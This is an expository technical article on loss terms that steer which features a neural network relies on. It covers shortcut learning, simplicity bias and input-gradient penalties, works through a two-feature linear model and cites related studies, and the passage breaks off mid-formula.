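# Loss terms that steer which features a neural network relies on, and what they cost

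## Why training data do not settle which features a network uses

A neural network learns to classify by adjusting its parameters until its outputs match the labels on a set of training examples. Often more than one feature of the inputs predicts those labels. Most photographs of ducks also show water, for example, so a network can label most of them correctly by detecting either the duck or the water. A network that relies on the water may mislabel a photograph of a duck in a car park. Since at least 2017, researchers have tried to control which features a network uses by adding a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The added term raises the loss when the network uses some features or lowers it when the network uses others.

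Supervised training starts from $N$ examples, each an input $x_n$ with a label $y_n$, and a model $f$ with parameters $\theta$ that turns an input into a probability for each possible label. A loss function $\ell$ scores each output. The usual one for classification, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. Training searches for the parameters with the lowest average loss:

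$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(x_n;\theta),\, y_n\big)$$

This sum depends on the inputs only through the model's outputs, so two parameter settings that give the same outputs on the $N$ examples have the same loss, even if they compute those outputs in different ways. A test set from the same source does little to distinguish the two models, because both will probably do well on it.

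Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built a dataset in which either of two rules gives perfect accuracy. Its images are five pixels by five, in four colours. In one class, the four corner pixels share a colour and the middle three pixels of the top row are three different colours; in the other class, neither condition holds. Their network consistently learned the corner rule from different random starting points, and switched to the top-row rule only when they penalised its use of the corners. Both rules fit the labels equally well, so this consistency must come from the network and the way it learns.

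### A real case: pneumonia and the hospital

In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained image networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They tested the networks on new X-rays from both institutions and on X-rays from a third source, in Indiana. Pneumonia was more common in the Mount Sinai data (34.2% of X-rays) than in the NIH data (1.2%), so knowing where an X-ray came from helps considerably in predicting its label.

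The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals combined and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave 0.861 on the combined set. Within a single hospital, where knowing the hospital cannot help, the same network scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

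A second network, trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, was right on more than 99.9% of X-rays from either hospital. Heat maps of its decisions highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. But in a sample of NIH images cut into 49 regions, about 36 regions on average each identified the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so painting over the token would have left most of the information about the hospital in place.

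That shows the pneumonia network could have used the hospital to make its predictions. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues assembled five training cohorts of 20,000 patients each. Every cohort drew half its patients from each hospital, and 5% of its patients overall had pneumonia. The cohorts differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
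|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the label, the better the network scored on data from the same source as its training data and the worse it scored on the Indiana data. The Indiana set had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the figures in the last column are rough (the first could lie anywhere from 0.552 to 0.730), but the pattern is the same in both directions.

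### Terms

The task in the waterbirds dataset is to sort pictures of birds into waterbirds and landbirds, and most of the waterbirds appear in front of water.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | A property of the input that a network can use for prediction: one input variable, a region, a word, or a concept such as colour | The bird's beak; the water behind it |
| Shortcut | A feature that predicts the label in the training data but not, or less well, where people will use the model | The water |
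| Core feature | A feature that people judge to be a sound basis for the prediction | The beak |
| Reliance | How much the model's output or accuracy changes when someone alters or removes a feature | Swapping the backgrounds cuts accuracy by 30 points |
| Attribution | A score computed from the model that estimates how much each feature contributed to an output | A heat map that is brightest over the water |
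| Input gradient | The derivative of the model's output with respect to its input, the simplest attribution | How fast the probability of "waterbird" rises as one pixel turns bluer |
| Mask | An annotation that marks, for one example, which inputs are relevant or irrelevant | A grid with 1 on every background pixel and 0 on the bird |
| In-distribution accuracy | Accuracy on test data drawn in the same way as the training data, shortcuts included | Score on new pictures where waterbirds are still mostly on water |
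| Shifted accuracy | Accuracy on test data without the link between shortcut and label, or with the link reversed | Score on pictures with backgrounds assigned at random |
| Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy on the subgroup of examples where the model does worst | Score on waterbirds on land |
| Plausibility | Agreement between a model's attributions and the features that people marked as relevant | The heat map covers the bird |
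| Fidelity | Agreement between an attribution and what actually changes the model's output | The heat map covers the water, and painting over the water changes the answer |

Whether a feature is core or a shortcut depends on the task and can't be determined from the image alone. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with the same birds. If someone wanted to sort the pictures by habitat, the water would be relevant and the beak spurious. The labels could be identical for both tasks, so a person has to specify which one is intended.

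Reliance and attribution are also easy to confuse. Measuring reliance requires changing the feature and recording what the model does. An attribution estimates reliance from only the model and an input, so many kinds are fast enough to compute at every step of training, but the estimate can be wrong.

Accuracy needs to be measured in several ways because a single figure can hide reliance on a shortcut. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) describes the usual groups, each of which pairs a label with a shortcut value, such as waterbird with water. If waterbirds on land are rare, a model can fail on nearly all of them and still have high average accuracy. In-distribution accuracy can even rise as a model relies more on the shortcut. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, pasted items of clothing onto photographs and added a shortcut: a coloured square, a matching type of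 background, or a tint over the whole image. As they raised the share of training images in which the shortcut agreed with the label from 50% to 95%, in-distribution accuracy rose and accuracy on images with random shortcuts fell.

Networks also learn shortcuts from data other than images. The 2024 survey cites models that predicted sheet-metal quality from production speed instead of the forces on the metal, and sentiment classifiers that used the distribution of common filler words. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026), audio classifiers trained on data with five planted correlations learned four of them as shortcuts, but not the fifth. A correlation in the data makes a shortcut possible, but a given network may not use it.

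### The preference for simple features

When two features each predict the label well, a network may rely on only one of them, even though using both would be safer. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They joined pairs of images so that every example in one class showed a handwritten 0 and a car, and every example in the other showed a handwritten 1 and a truck. The vehicles alone are enough for 95.4% accuracy. They then randomised one half of each test image at a time, which broke that half's link with the label. Randomising the vehicles had no effect on any of the four standard image networks they tried, but randomising the digits scrambled the outputs of all four.

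For their artificial data, Shah and colleagues count a feature as simpler if a decision boundary using only that feature needs fewer straight pieces to classify as well as possible. Networks used the simple feature even when it was less predictive. On a dataset where the simple feature allowed 95% accuracy and each complex feature allowed 100%, the networks reached about 95%, although the same networks reached 100% once the simple feature was removed.

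*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the digits and vehicles and examines the networks' internals, treating the top-ranked components of their spectrum as the most important features. By that measure, the networks do learn the vehicles. A network may therefore contain a feature that has no influence on its output.

Simplicity is one of several things that make a feature easy to use. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They generated data from two hidden variables and amplified one of them. With enough amplification, networks relied more on a variable that was right 85% of the time than on one that was right 90% of the time. Linear models showed little of this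 bias, but a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it, and extra depth made it worse. In images, size has an effect similar to amplification. A standard image network relied more on the larger of two coloured shapes even when its colour was less predictive, which may partly explain why networks so often rely on backgrounds rather than the objects in front of them.

Hermann and colleagues count a model's reliance on a shortcut as bias only where it exceeds that of the statistically best classifier. When features are correlated, the best classifier for the training distribution also relies on the shortcut to some extent. Part of what people call shortcut learning is therefore correct inference about the training population, which differs from the population of interest. Removing that part can reduce accuracy on the training distribution, even for an ideal learner.

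Networks appear to rely on spurious features partly because they learn them faster. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of training, that a network fits the spurious feature faster than the core one early on, and reports the same in experiments. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that, in nonlinear networks, standard training learns a linear shortcut before a true signal that is an exclusive-or of inputs.

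Would more data fix it? Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as compression. In their account the learner ends up with the model $p$ that minimises

$$L(p) + N\,D(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and $D(p)$ the average number of bits per label lost because its predictions differ from the true probabilities. The first cost is fixed and the second grows with the number of examples. Rearranging, a complex core feature displaces a simple shortcut when

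$$N > \frac{L_{\text{core}} - L_{\text{shortcut}}}{D_{\text{shortcut}} - D_{\text{core}}}$$

In theory, if a shortcut predicts the training labels as well as the core feature does, no amount of data of the same kind will make a network switch from the shortcut to the core feature. On coloured, watermarked digits, the predicted dataset sizes for switching correlated at 0.976 with the sizes at which real networks switched. More data did harm in one version of the task, where the watermarks were harder to learn than the digit shapes but more predictive. With enough examples, the networks switched from using the shapes to using the watermarks. The theory assumes models that each use a separate set of features, whereas real networks combine features and switch gradually.

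### What weight decay does

A regulariser is a term added to the loss to favour some solutions over others. Weight decay, a very common regulariser, adds the sum of the squared parameters, $\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_i \theta_i^2$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each training step then shrinks every parameter by a small fraction, so only parameters that keep reducing the task loss stay large. This usually produces a smoother function that fits less of the noise.

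The weight penalty depends only on the sizes of the parameters, not on what they respond to. In a linear model, swapping the weights on "beak" and "water" leaves the penalty unchanged. If anything, the penalty indirectly favours conspicuous features, because an input that varies over a wide range needs only a small weight.

Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, analyzed a linear layer whose inputs include both shortcuts and causes that nobody has labelled as such. Squared penalties shrink the weights on both the shortcuts and the unlabelled causes. A penalty on absolute values, which pushes many weights to exactly zero, can be worse because it may keep a shortcut and drop a cause that is perfectly correlated with it.

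Experiments show that networks trained with common regularisers can still rely on misleading features. Ross and colleagues put a grey square in a corner of each image of a handwritten digit. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Their network, trained with weight decay, scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images; without the squares, it scored 98% and 96%. The pneumonia networks of Zech and colleagues also used weight decay. Shah and colleagues report that the preference for the simplest feature also persists under dropout, a regulariser that switches off random units during training.

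### Names for the practice

The labels lack the information the loss needs to favour the beak over the water, and a mask is the usual way to provide it. A feature regulariser is a term, added to the training loss, that depends on how much the model uses chosen features. Its strength, λ, is its weight relative to the ordinary task loss.

The literature has no settled name for this. Dembinsky and colleagues call it explanation-guided learning, and Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, call it machine learning from explanations. Other papers use explanation regularisation, attribution priors or model guidance, and "right for the right reasons", from the title of the 2017 paper, has become a slogan for the aim. Most of these names emphasise explanations because many of the loss terms act on attributions. The names also make it easy to assume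 that correcting a model's explanation corrects the model, which Dembinsky and colleagues treat as an open empirical question.

The problem also has several names. The 2024 survey finds separate lines of research under "shortcuts", "spurious correlations", "confounders" and "Clever Hans behaviour", the last named after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the questioners' faces. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) still uses three of these names in its title.

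Using loss terms to influence which features a network relies on is also called "feature steering", but that name also refers to editing a trained language model's internal activations while it runs. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested this second technique on two Llama models. A feature regulariser instead changes the model's parameters during training, so the finished model runs without any intervention.

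## The penalised loss, worked through in a model with two features

A feature regulariser enters the training loss as a second term:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(x_n;\theta),\, y_n\big) + \lambda\, R(\theta)$$

Here $R$ measures how much the model uses the unwanted features. Heo and colleagues write it, for the methods that penalise attributions, as

$$R(\theta) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert s(x_n) \odot m_n \rVert^2$$

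where $s(x_n)$ holds one importance score per input variable, the mask $m_n$ is 1 at the irrelevant variables and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Only the scores of irrelevant variables count. Blunk, Penzel and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Debiasing*, also subtract a similar sum for features that the model should use more, which rewards their use. As they point out, a tiny λ leaves ordinary training unchanged, and a huge λ can make the model disregard the labels. A small linear model shows what happens in between, and every number in it can be worked out by hand.

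### Two features, one of them penalised

Suppose the target $y$ is a number with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model receives two noisy readings of it. Subscripts now number the features, not the examples. The core feature is $x_1 = y + e_1$, where the noise $e_1$ has variance 1. The shortcut is $x_2 = y + e_2$, where the noise $e_2$ has variance 0.25. Both noises have mean 0 and are independent of $y$ and of each other. The shortcut is the more accurate reading in the training data because its noise has a smaller variance.

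The model is $f = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. Its input gradient for $x_2$ is $w_2$, whatever the input, so penalising the squared input gradient means adding $\lambda w_2^2$. With unlimited training data, the task loss is the expected squared error. The model's mistake on one example is

$$y - f = (1 - w_1 - w_2)\,y - w_1 e_1 - w_2 e_2$$

and because the three parts are independent, their variances add up to the expected squared error:

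$$(1 - w_1 - w_2)^2 + w_1^2 + 0.25\, w_2^2$$

Adding the penalty gives

$$(1 - w_1 - w_2)^2 + w_1^2 + (0.25 + \lambda)\, w_2^2$$

λ appears only next to the 0.25. **The penalty therefore acts exactly as if the shortcut's noise variance were 0.25 + λ.** Write $v$ for that sum. Setting both derivatives to zero gives the weights:

$$w_1 = \frac{v}{2v+1}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{1}{2v+1}$$

The table shows these weights and their squared error in-distribution and under two kinds of shift. "Broken" means that $x_2$ is independent of $y$ but still has variance 1.25. "Weakened" means that $x_2$ still tracks $y$, but with noise variance 1 instead of 0.25.

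| λ | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Error, in-distribution | Error, shortcut broken | Error, shortcut weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 1.278 | 0.500 |
| 0.75 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.694 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.447 | 0.105 | 0.403 | 0.519 | 0.411 |
| ∞ | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

When the shortcut breaks, the model trained without the penalty has an error of 1.278, which is worse than the error of 1 from always guessing 0. Fully suppressing the shortcut lowers the model's error to 0.5 but triples its in-distribution error, because 0.5 is the lowest error possible with the core feature alone.

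The first small increase in λ gives by far the best trade-off. Raising λ from 0 to 0.1 increases in-distribution error by only 0.005 and reduces the error with a broken shortcut by 0.172. This happens because in-distribution error has its minimum at λ = 0, so its curve is flat there, while the error with a broken shortcut is already falling steeply. The trade-off is poor at large λ, where going from λ = 4 to infinity adds 0.097 to the in-distribution error and removes only 0.019 from the error with a broken shortcut.

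The "broken" column also tests reliance. Blunk and colleagues use this test on regression data. They replace a feature with random noise of the same mean and variance, record how much the error rises, and divide by the rise at λ = 0. By this measure, reliance on $x_2$ falls to 40% at λ = 0.75 and about 10% at λ = 4. The size of the gradient differs from reliance even in this small model. It is set by the weight $w_2$, which falls more slowly, to 50% and 16%, because when a model relies more on the core feature, its error also rises less when the shortcut fails.

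The model moves gradually from one feature to the other. Ross and colleagues saw something similar in a real network trained on their images, which either of two rules could classify. Over a wide range of penalty strengths, the network used a mixture of both rules.

### A shortcut that still carries some information

Many shortcuts become less reliable outside the training data but remain informative. For example, water behind a bird is still some evidence of a waterbird in places where the link is weaker than in the training photographs. The last column of the table covers this case. Complete suppression is as bad there as no penalty, with both giving 0.5, while the intermediate λ = 0.75 gives 0.333.

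λ = 0.75 is the best value here because, under the noise interpretation, it fits the model as if the shortcut's noise variance were already 1, which is what it will be in use. In general, the best λ is the shortcut's noise variance in use minus its noise variance in training. An infinite penalty is right only if the shortcut will carry no information in use.

Removing the shortcut and leaving it alone tie only if the shortcut's noise variance is exactly 1 once the model is in use; removal is worse below 1 and better above it. But some finite penalty beats both whenever the shortcut has become noisier and still tracks $y$. Finding that penalty requires knowing roughly how much the shortcut will weaken, which can't be estimated from the training data. This is one reason λ is hard to choose in practice.

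### Ridge regression

Statisticians have used a close relative of this penalty for decades. Ridge regression, which Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, traces to a 1970 paper by Hoerl and Kennard, is linear regression with weight decay, here weighted by λ. The solution is the ordinary least-squares formula with λ added to each diagonal entry of one matrix. The two-feature model has the same form, except that λ goes into only one entry:

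$$\begin{pmatrix} w_1 \\ w_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1.25 + \lambda \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix holds the variances and the covariance of the two inputs, and the vector holds their covariances with $y$.

The penalty is useful here because it targets the shortcut's weight. Ordinary ridge penalises both weights equally, so the shortcut's weight always stays larger. When the shortcut is broken, the lowest error ridge can reach is about 0.77, compared with 0.5 for the targeted penalty.

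Untargeted ridge can even create reliance on spurious features. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study data whose labels depend only on the core features, plus noise. They measure reliance by pairing the spurious features of one example with the core features of an unrelated one, and checking how strongly the output still varies with the first example's label. Given enough data, linear regression without a penalty shows almost no such reliance. As the ridge penalty λ increases, the reliance rises at first, and falls only when λ is large enough to shrink the whole output. This is probably because ridge pulls the weights of correlated variables towards each other, an effect Hastie describes, which shifts some of the core features' weight onto the spurious features correlated with them.

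Bombari and Mondelli also prove that, with enough examples per input variable, the λ with the lowest in-distribution error lies where reliance on the spurious features is still rising with λ. Someone who tunes ordinary ridge regression on held-out data from the same distribution will therefore pick a λ at which the model uses those features.

### Noise and gradient penalties

Replacing the penalty with fresh random noise of variance λ, added to $x_2$ each time the model sees an example, leaves the expected loss unchanged. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, note that the equivalence between added noise and a ridge penalty is exact for linear regression.

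For a nonlinear network the match is only approximate. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, derived it by adding independent noise of variance $\eta^2$ to every input and expanding the network's output around the clean input. Terms with a single noise factor average to zero. For squared error, what remains is the ordinary error plus

$$\eta^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 + (f - y)\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}\right]$$

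The second sum has no lower bound, so it would be awkward to use as a penalty. But the best possible network outputs the average target for each input, so near the optimum $f - y$ averages close to zero, and so does the second sum. This leaves the squared input gradients, with $\eta^2$ in place of λ. If we add noise only to the masked inputs, the same argument leaves only their squared gradients.

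Bishop's result requires small noise, a large dataset and a network flexible enough to fit the average target for each input. It applies only to the minimum of the loss, so training with noise and training with the penalty may follow different paths.

Classification changes the penalty as well. In logistic regression, Wager and colleagues find that input noise of variance $\sigma^2$ amounts to roughly

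$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\lVert w \rVert^2 \sum_n p_n(1 - p_n)$$

where $p_n$ is the predicted probability of the positive class. The factor $p_n(1-p_n)$ is largest at one half, so a model can lower the penalty by shrinking its weights or by making more confident predictions. A shortcut that makes the model confident thus offsets part of its own penalty. The offset is probably smaller than the formula implies, since the approximation understates the true penalty for very confident predictions.

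Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Conditioning noise is a free regularizer for LoRA fine-tuning*, used noise well outside the range of Bishop's small-noise argument. They fine-tuned an image-generating model on clean tissue slides, so that its errors would flag slides with air bubbles, folds or pen marks. Adding random noise to one of the model's inputs during fine-tuning widened the gap between flawed and clean images from 1.34 standard deviations to between 1.71 and 1.82. They attribute the gain to a gradient penalty on that input. But varying the size of the noise eightfold, which should multiply such a penalty by 64, made no difference beyond the variation between training runs. They acknowledge that the small-noise argument doesn't explain this.

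A direct gradient penalty is older than Bishop's result. Drucker and Le Cun (1992), in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, added a term to the loss so that small changes in the input would leave the output unchanged. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) describes this term as using the gradient of the loss, not of the output. In the two-feature model, the average squared gradient of the loss is $4E(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$, where $E$ is the in-distribution error. This penalty weakens as the model fits better, and it applies to the core feature as well as the shortcut.

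Ross compares a uniform penalty on output gradients to "Ridge regression on the model's local linear approximations". The 2017 method of Ross and colleagues becomes this uniform penalty if its mask marks every input as irrelevant. They added the mask, which selects the inputs whose gradients are penalised, just as choosing one diagonal entry of the ridge penalty matrix selects the weight to penalise.

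### An unmasked copy

Suppose the linear model has a third input, $x_3$, which is an exact copy of $x_2$ but is left out of the mask. The two weights affect the predictions only through their sum, $w_2 + w_3$, so the model can set $w_2 = 0$ and $w_3 = 0.667$. The penalty is then zero for every λ, in-distribution error returns to 0.167, and the error is 1.278 if the shortcut and its copy break together. The regulariser has only moved the weight from $x_2$ to its copy. The attribution for $x_2$ would be zero, so anyone who checked only the masked input would conclude that the penalty had worked.

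The copy doesn't have to be exact. Suppose $x_3$ is $x_2$ plus further noise of variance 0.25, and λ is infinite. The model then gives $x_3$ a weight of 0.5, and its error when the shortcut breaks is 1.0, no better than always guessing 0.

Masking all the copies helps, but it weakens the penalty. Ridge gives identical variables identical weights, as Hastie notes, and splitting a weight evenly over $k$ copies divides the sum of squares by $k$. So $k$ masked copies under strength λ behave like a single feature under strength λ/$k$. With λ = 4, the error after a break is 0.938 for 16 copies, compared with 0.519 for a single feature.

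Heo and colleagues prove a version of this for training with random noise. In their example, $D$ masked inputs each equal the target, and the one relevant input has noise variance $1/K$. The relevant input gets a weight of $K/(K+D)$, which shrinks towards zero as $D$ grows, because the independent noise on the masked inputs averages out. They present this as a drawback of perturbing the inputs and recommend adding a gradient penalty. That wouldn't remove the problem in a linear model, where the gradient penalty and the noise are equivalent.

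Images contain many features that partly duplicate one another. In the chest X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied, most regions were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

### What does not carry over to deep networks

In the linear model, $w_2$ gives the shortcut's effect at every input. A network's input gradient differs from point to point, but the penalty acts only at the training examples. Suppose a shortcut $x$ is always 0 or 1 in the training data, and the output depends on it through $3x^2 - 2x^3$. The slope is zero at both values, so the penalty is zero, yet switching the shortcut from 0 to 1 moves the output from 0 to 1.

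Heo and colleagues produced a milder version with a small network on two-dimensional data. They penalised the gradient along the vertical axis, and the decision boundary came out nearly vertical at every training point but curved between them. It straightened only when they added strong weight decay. They also prove that, for a family of smooth random functions, forcing the gradient to zero at every training point still leaves the output dependent on the shortcut elsewhere. This dependence shrinks only as the functions get smoother, but strong smoothing also limits how sharply the model can respond to the core feature. Small noise has a similar limit to the gradient penalty, as *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) concludes that it flattens the function near the training data.

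The λ = 0 row of the table may also be misleading for wide networks. Bombari and Mondelli found that a wide two-layer network relied on spurious features even with almost no weight penalty, while linear regression did not. They prove that a simpler wide model, with a fixed random hidden layer, predicts like linear regression with a ridge penalty already applied. A wide network may therefore have something like an untargeted penalty before anyone adds a feature regulariser.

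Finally, the table assumes that training finds the exact minimum. Blunk and colleagues tested a small network on a regression task with nine inputs, any six of which contain all the information, and penalised the use of three. The other six are enough to predict perfectly, so the exact minimum would have zero squared error at any λ. With one of their measures of feature use, the network's squared error rose from 0.002 at λ = 1 to 0.029 at λ = 100 and 0.657 at λ = 10,000.

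## Penalising the input gradient

A neural network's input gradient changes from one input to the next, so training has to recompute it at every step. Ross and colleagues built that computation into the loss in 2017. Heo and colleagues note that many later methods keep the structure of this loss and replace only its measure of importance.

### The 2017 loss

The masks form a matrix $A$ with one row per training example and one column per input variable. The entry $A_{nd}$ is 1 if input $d$ should be irrelevant to the prediction for example $n$, and 0 otherwise. Let $p_{nk}$ be the probability that the network gives to class $k$ on example $n$, and let $y_{nk}$ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. The loss has three parts, with the labels that Ross and colleagues gave them:

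$$L(\theta) = \underbrace{-\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log p_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}} + \underbrace{\lambda \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log p_{nk}\right)^2}_{\text{right reasons}} + \underbrace{\beta\sum_i \theta_i^2}_{\text{regular}}$$

The outer terms are cross-entropy and weight decay. The middle term sums the log probabilities of all the classes, takes the derivative of that sum with respect to each masked input, and squares each derivative. An example whose row in $A$ is all zeros adds nothing to the middle term, so not every example needs to be annotated.

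Because each example has its own row, an input can be irrelevant in one image and relevant in another. Ross and colleagues needed this for their handwritten digits, where the misleading grey square could be in any corner. They also considered deleting the masked inputs, but people draw masks imprecisely, and a penalty still lets the network use a wrongly masked input if it is useful enough. Altering the masked inputs at random would have required deciding what to replace them with for each kind of data.

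### One training step

Ross and colleagues trained a small network, with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units, on batches of 256 examples. Each step goes as follows:

1. A forward pass computes the class probabilities and the cross-entropy.
2. A backward pass computes the derivative of the summed log probabilities with respect to every input.
3. The program multiplies these derivatives by the mask, squares them, adds them up and combines the result with the other two parts of the loss.
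4. A further backward pass differentiates the total with respect to every parameter, and the optimiser changes the parameters to reduce it.

Ordinary training needs only the forward pass and the final backward pass. With the penalty, the final pass has to differentiate something that is already a derivative. This is possible because the input gradient is itself a formula in the weights. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, write one layer of it as

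$$d^{(k-1)} = \big(W^{(k)}\big)^{\top} d^{(k)} \odot \sigma'\big(\hat{z}^{(k-1)}\big)$$

where $d^{(k)}$ is the derivative of the output with respect to the values entering layer $k$'s activation function, $W^{(k)}$ holds that layer's weights, and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the activation function at the layer below. Starting from the output and applying this repeatedly gives the input gradient.

A small network shows how the penalty changes the weights. Each hidden unit computes $h_j = \max(0, w_j \cdot x)$, and the output is $z = \sum_j v_j h_j$. The gradient of $z$ with respect to a shortcut input $s$ is then the sum of $v_j w_{js}$ over the active units (those with $h_j > 0$). If two units are active, with $v_j = 1$ and shortcut weights of 0.5 and 0.3, the gradient is 0.8 and its square is 0.64. The derivative of the square with respect to each shortcut weight is $2 \times 0.8 \times 1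 = 1.6$, so one gradient descent step with learning rate 0.1 lowers the weights to 0.34 and 0.14. If the $v_j$ stay fixed, the gradient falls to 0.48.

But the penalty also has a derivative with respect to the $v_j$, so they change too. Shrinking $v_j$ weakens the unit's response to all of its inputs, including core features. A unit that is off for this example contributes nothing to the gradient, so the penalty doesn't change its weight on the shortcut, even if another image would switch the unit on.

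The method is practical because input gradients are quick to compute. Ross and colleagues compared them with LIME, which explains a prediction by altering the input many times and fitting a simple model to the outputs. On a laptop, LIME took 1.54 seconds per digit image, while computing the input gradient took 0.000045 seconds. At LIME's speed, explaining one batch would take more than six minutes.

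### Why shrink gradients instead of enlarging them

A loss could also push up the gradients on relevant inputs. Ross and colleagues decided against this because nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be, and in many good models they should be small. If a photograph plainly shows a duck, for example, slightly changing one pixel of the beak should hardly affect the answer. The gradient on an irrelevant input, by contrast, should be zero. Heo and colleagues explain that many methods penalise only the irrelevant inputs because a reward for large gradients would have no natural upper limit.

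The drawback is that a network can satisfy the penalty by becoming less sensitive to everything. Heo and colleagues found signs of this on a harder version of the digit task, in which the decoy fills half the image. After training with the penalty, the median size of the gradient over the decoy half was only 0.0023, but the gradient over the digit half was also tiny, only about four times as large. They suspect the penalty smoothed the whole function.

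### What the penalty does with two classes

The sum over classes in the 2017 loss has a consequence that is easy to miss. With two classes, let $p$ be the probability of one of them and $z$ its logit, the number that the network converts into a probability through $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Differentiating the two log probabilities gives

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial x} = (1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}, \qquad \frac{\partial \log (1-p)}{\partial x} = -p\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}$$

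and their sum is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\big[\log p + \log(1-p)\big] = (1-2p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}$$

The penalty is therefore $(1-2p)^2$ times the squared gradient of the logit. It is zero at $p = 0.5$ and approaches the full squared gradient as $p$ nears 0 or 1. By contrast, adding input noise in logistic regression is equivalent to a penalty that is largest at $p = 0.5$.

The penalty is zero when the network is undecided, which is a drawback because a small change in the shortcut can then flip the answer. The penalty may also take effect late, because a two-class network usually starts training with probabilities near one half. By the time the network is confident enough for the penalty to have much effect, it may already rely on the shortcut.

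With $K$ classes, the same calculation gives

$$\sum_{k} (1 - K p_k)\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x}$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$. The blind spot remains. Suppose two classes have probability one half each, and the shortcut raises the logit of one exactly as fast as it lowers the other's. The two contributions cancel and the penalty is zero, even though the shortcut decides the answer.

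### Penalising the probability or the logits

Penalising the gradient of a different output changes how the examples are weighted. The gradient of the probability itself is $p(1-p)$ times the logit's gradient. Ross and colleagues also tried the log probability of only the predicted class, whose gradient is $(1-p)$ times the logit's gradient when $p$ is the larger probability. The table shows the factor that multiplies the logit's squared gradient for each output.

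| Probability of the predicted class | Sum of log probabilities | Log probability of the predicted class | Probability | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.0576 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.0081 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1 |

A penalty on the probability's input gradient almost disappears once the network is confident, so it would have little effect on a network that has learned the shortcut thoroughly and is sure of nearly all its training examples. This may be partly why Ross and colleagues got the best results with log probabilities. It can't be the only reason, because the log probability of the predicted class has the same weakness and did about as well as the sum of log probabilities. They preferred the sum because it was slightly more stable, and suggest that the predicted-class version may suffer from jumps at the decision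 boundary, where the predicted class changes.

*GradMask* (2019) uses the last column. Its target is overfitting in medical imaging, where a network trained on few examples may learn artefacts specific to one hospital. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, give the penalty as

$$\lambda\,\left\lVert \frac{\partial\, |z_0 - z_1|}{\partial x} \odot (1 - r) \right\rVert_2$$

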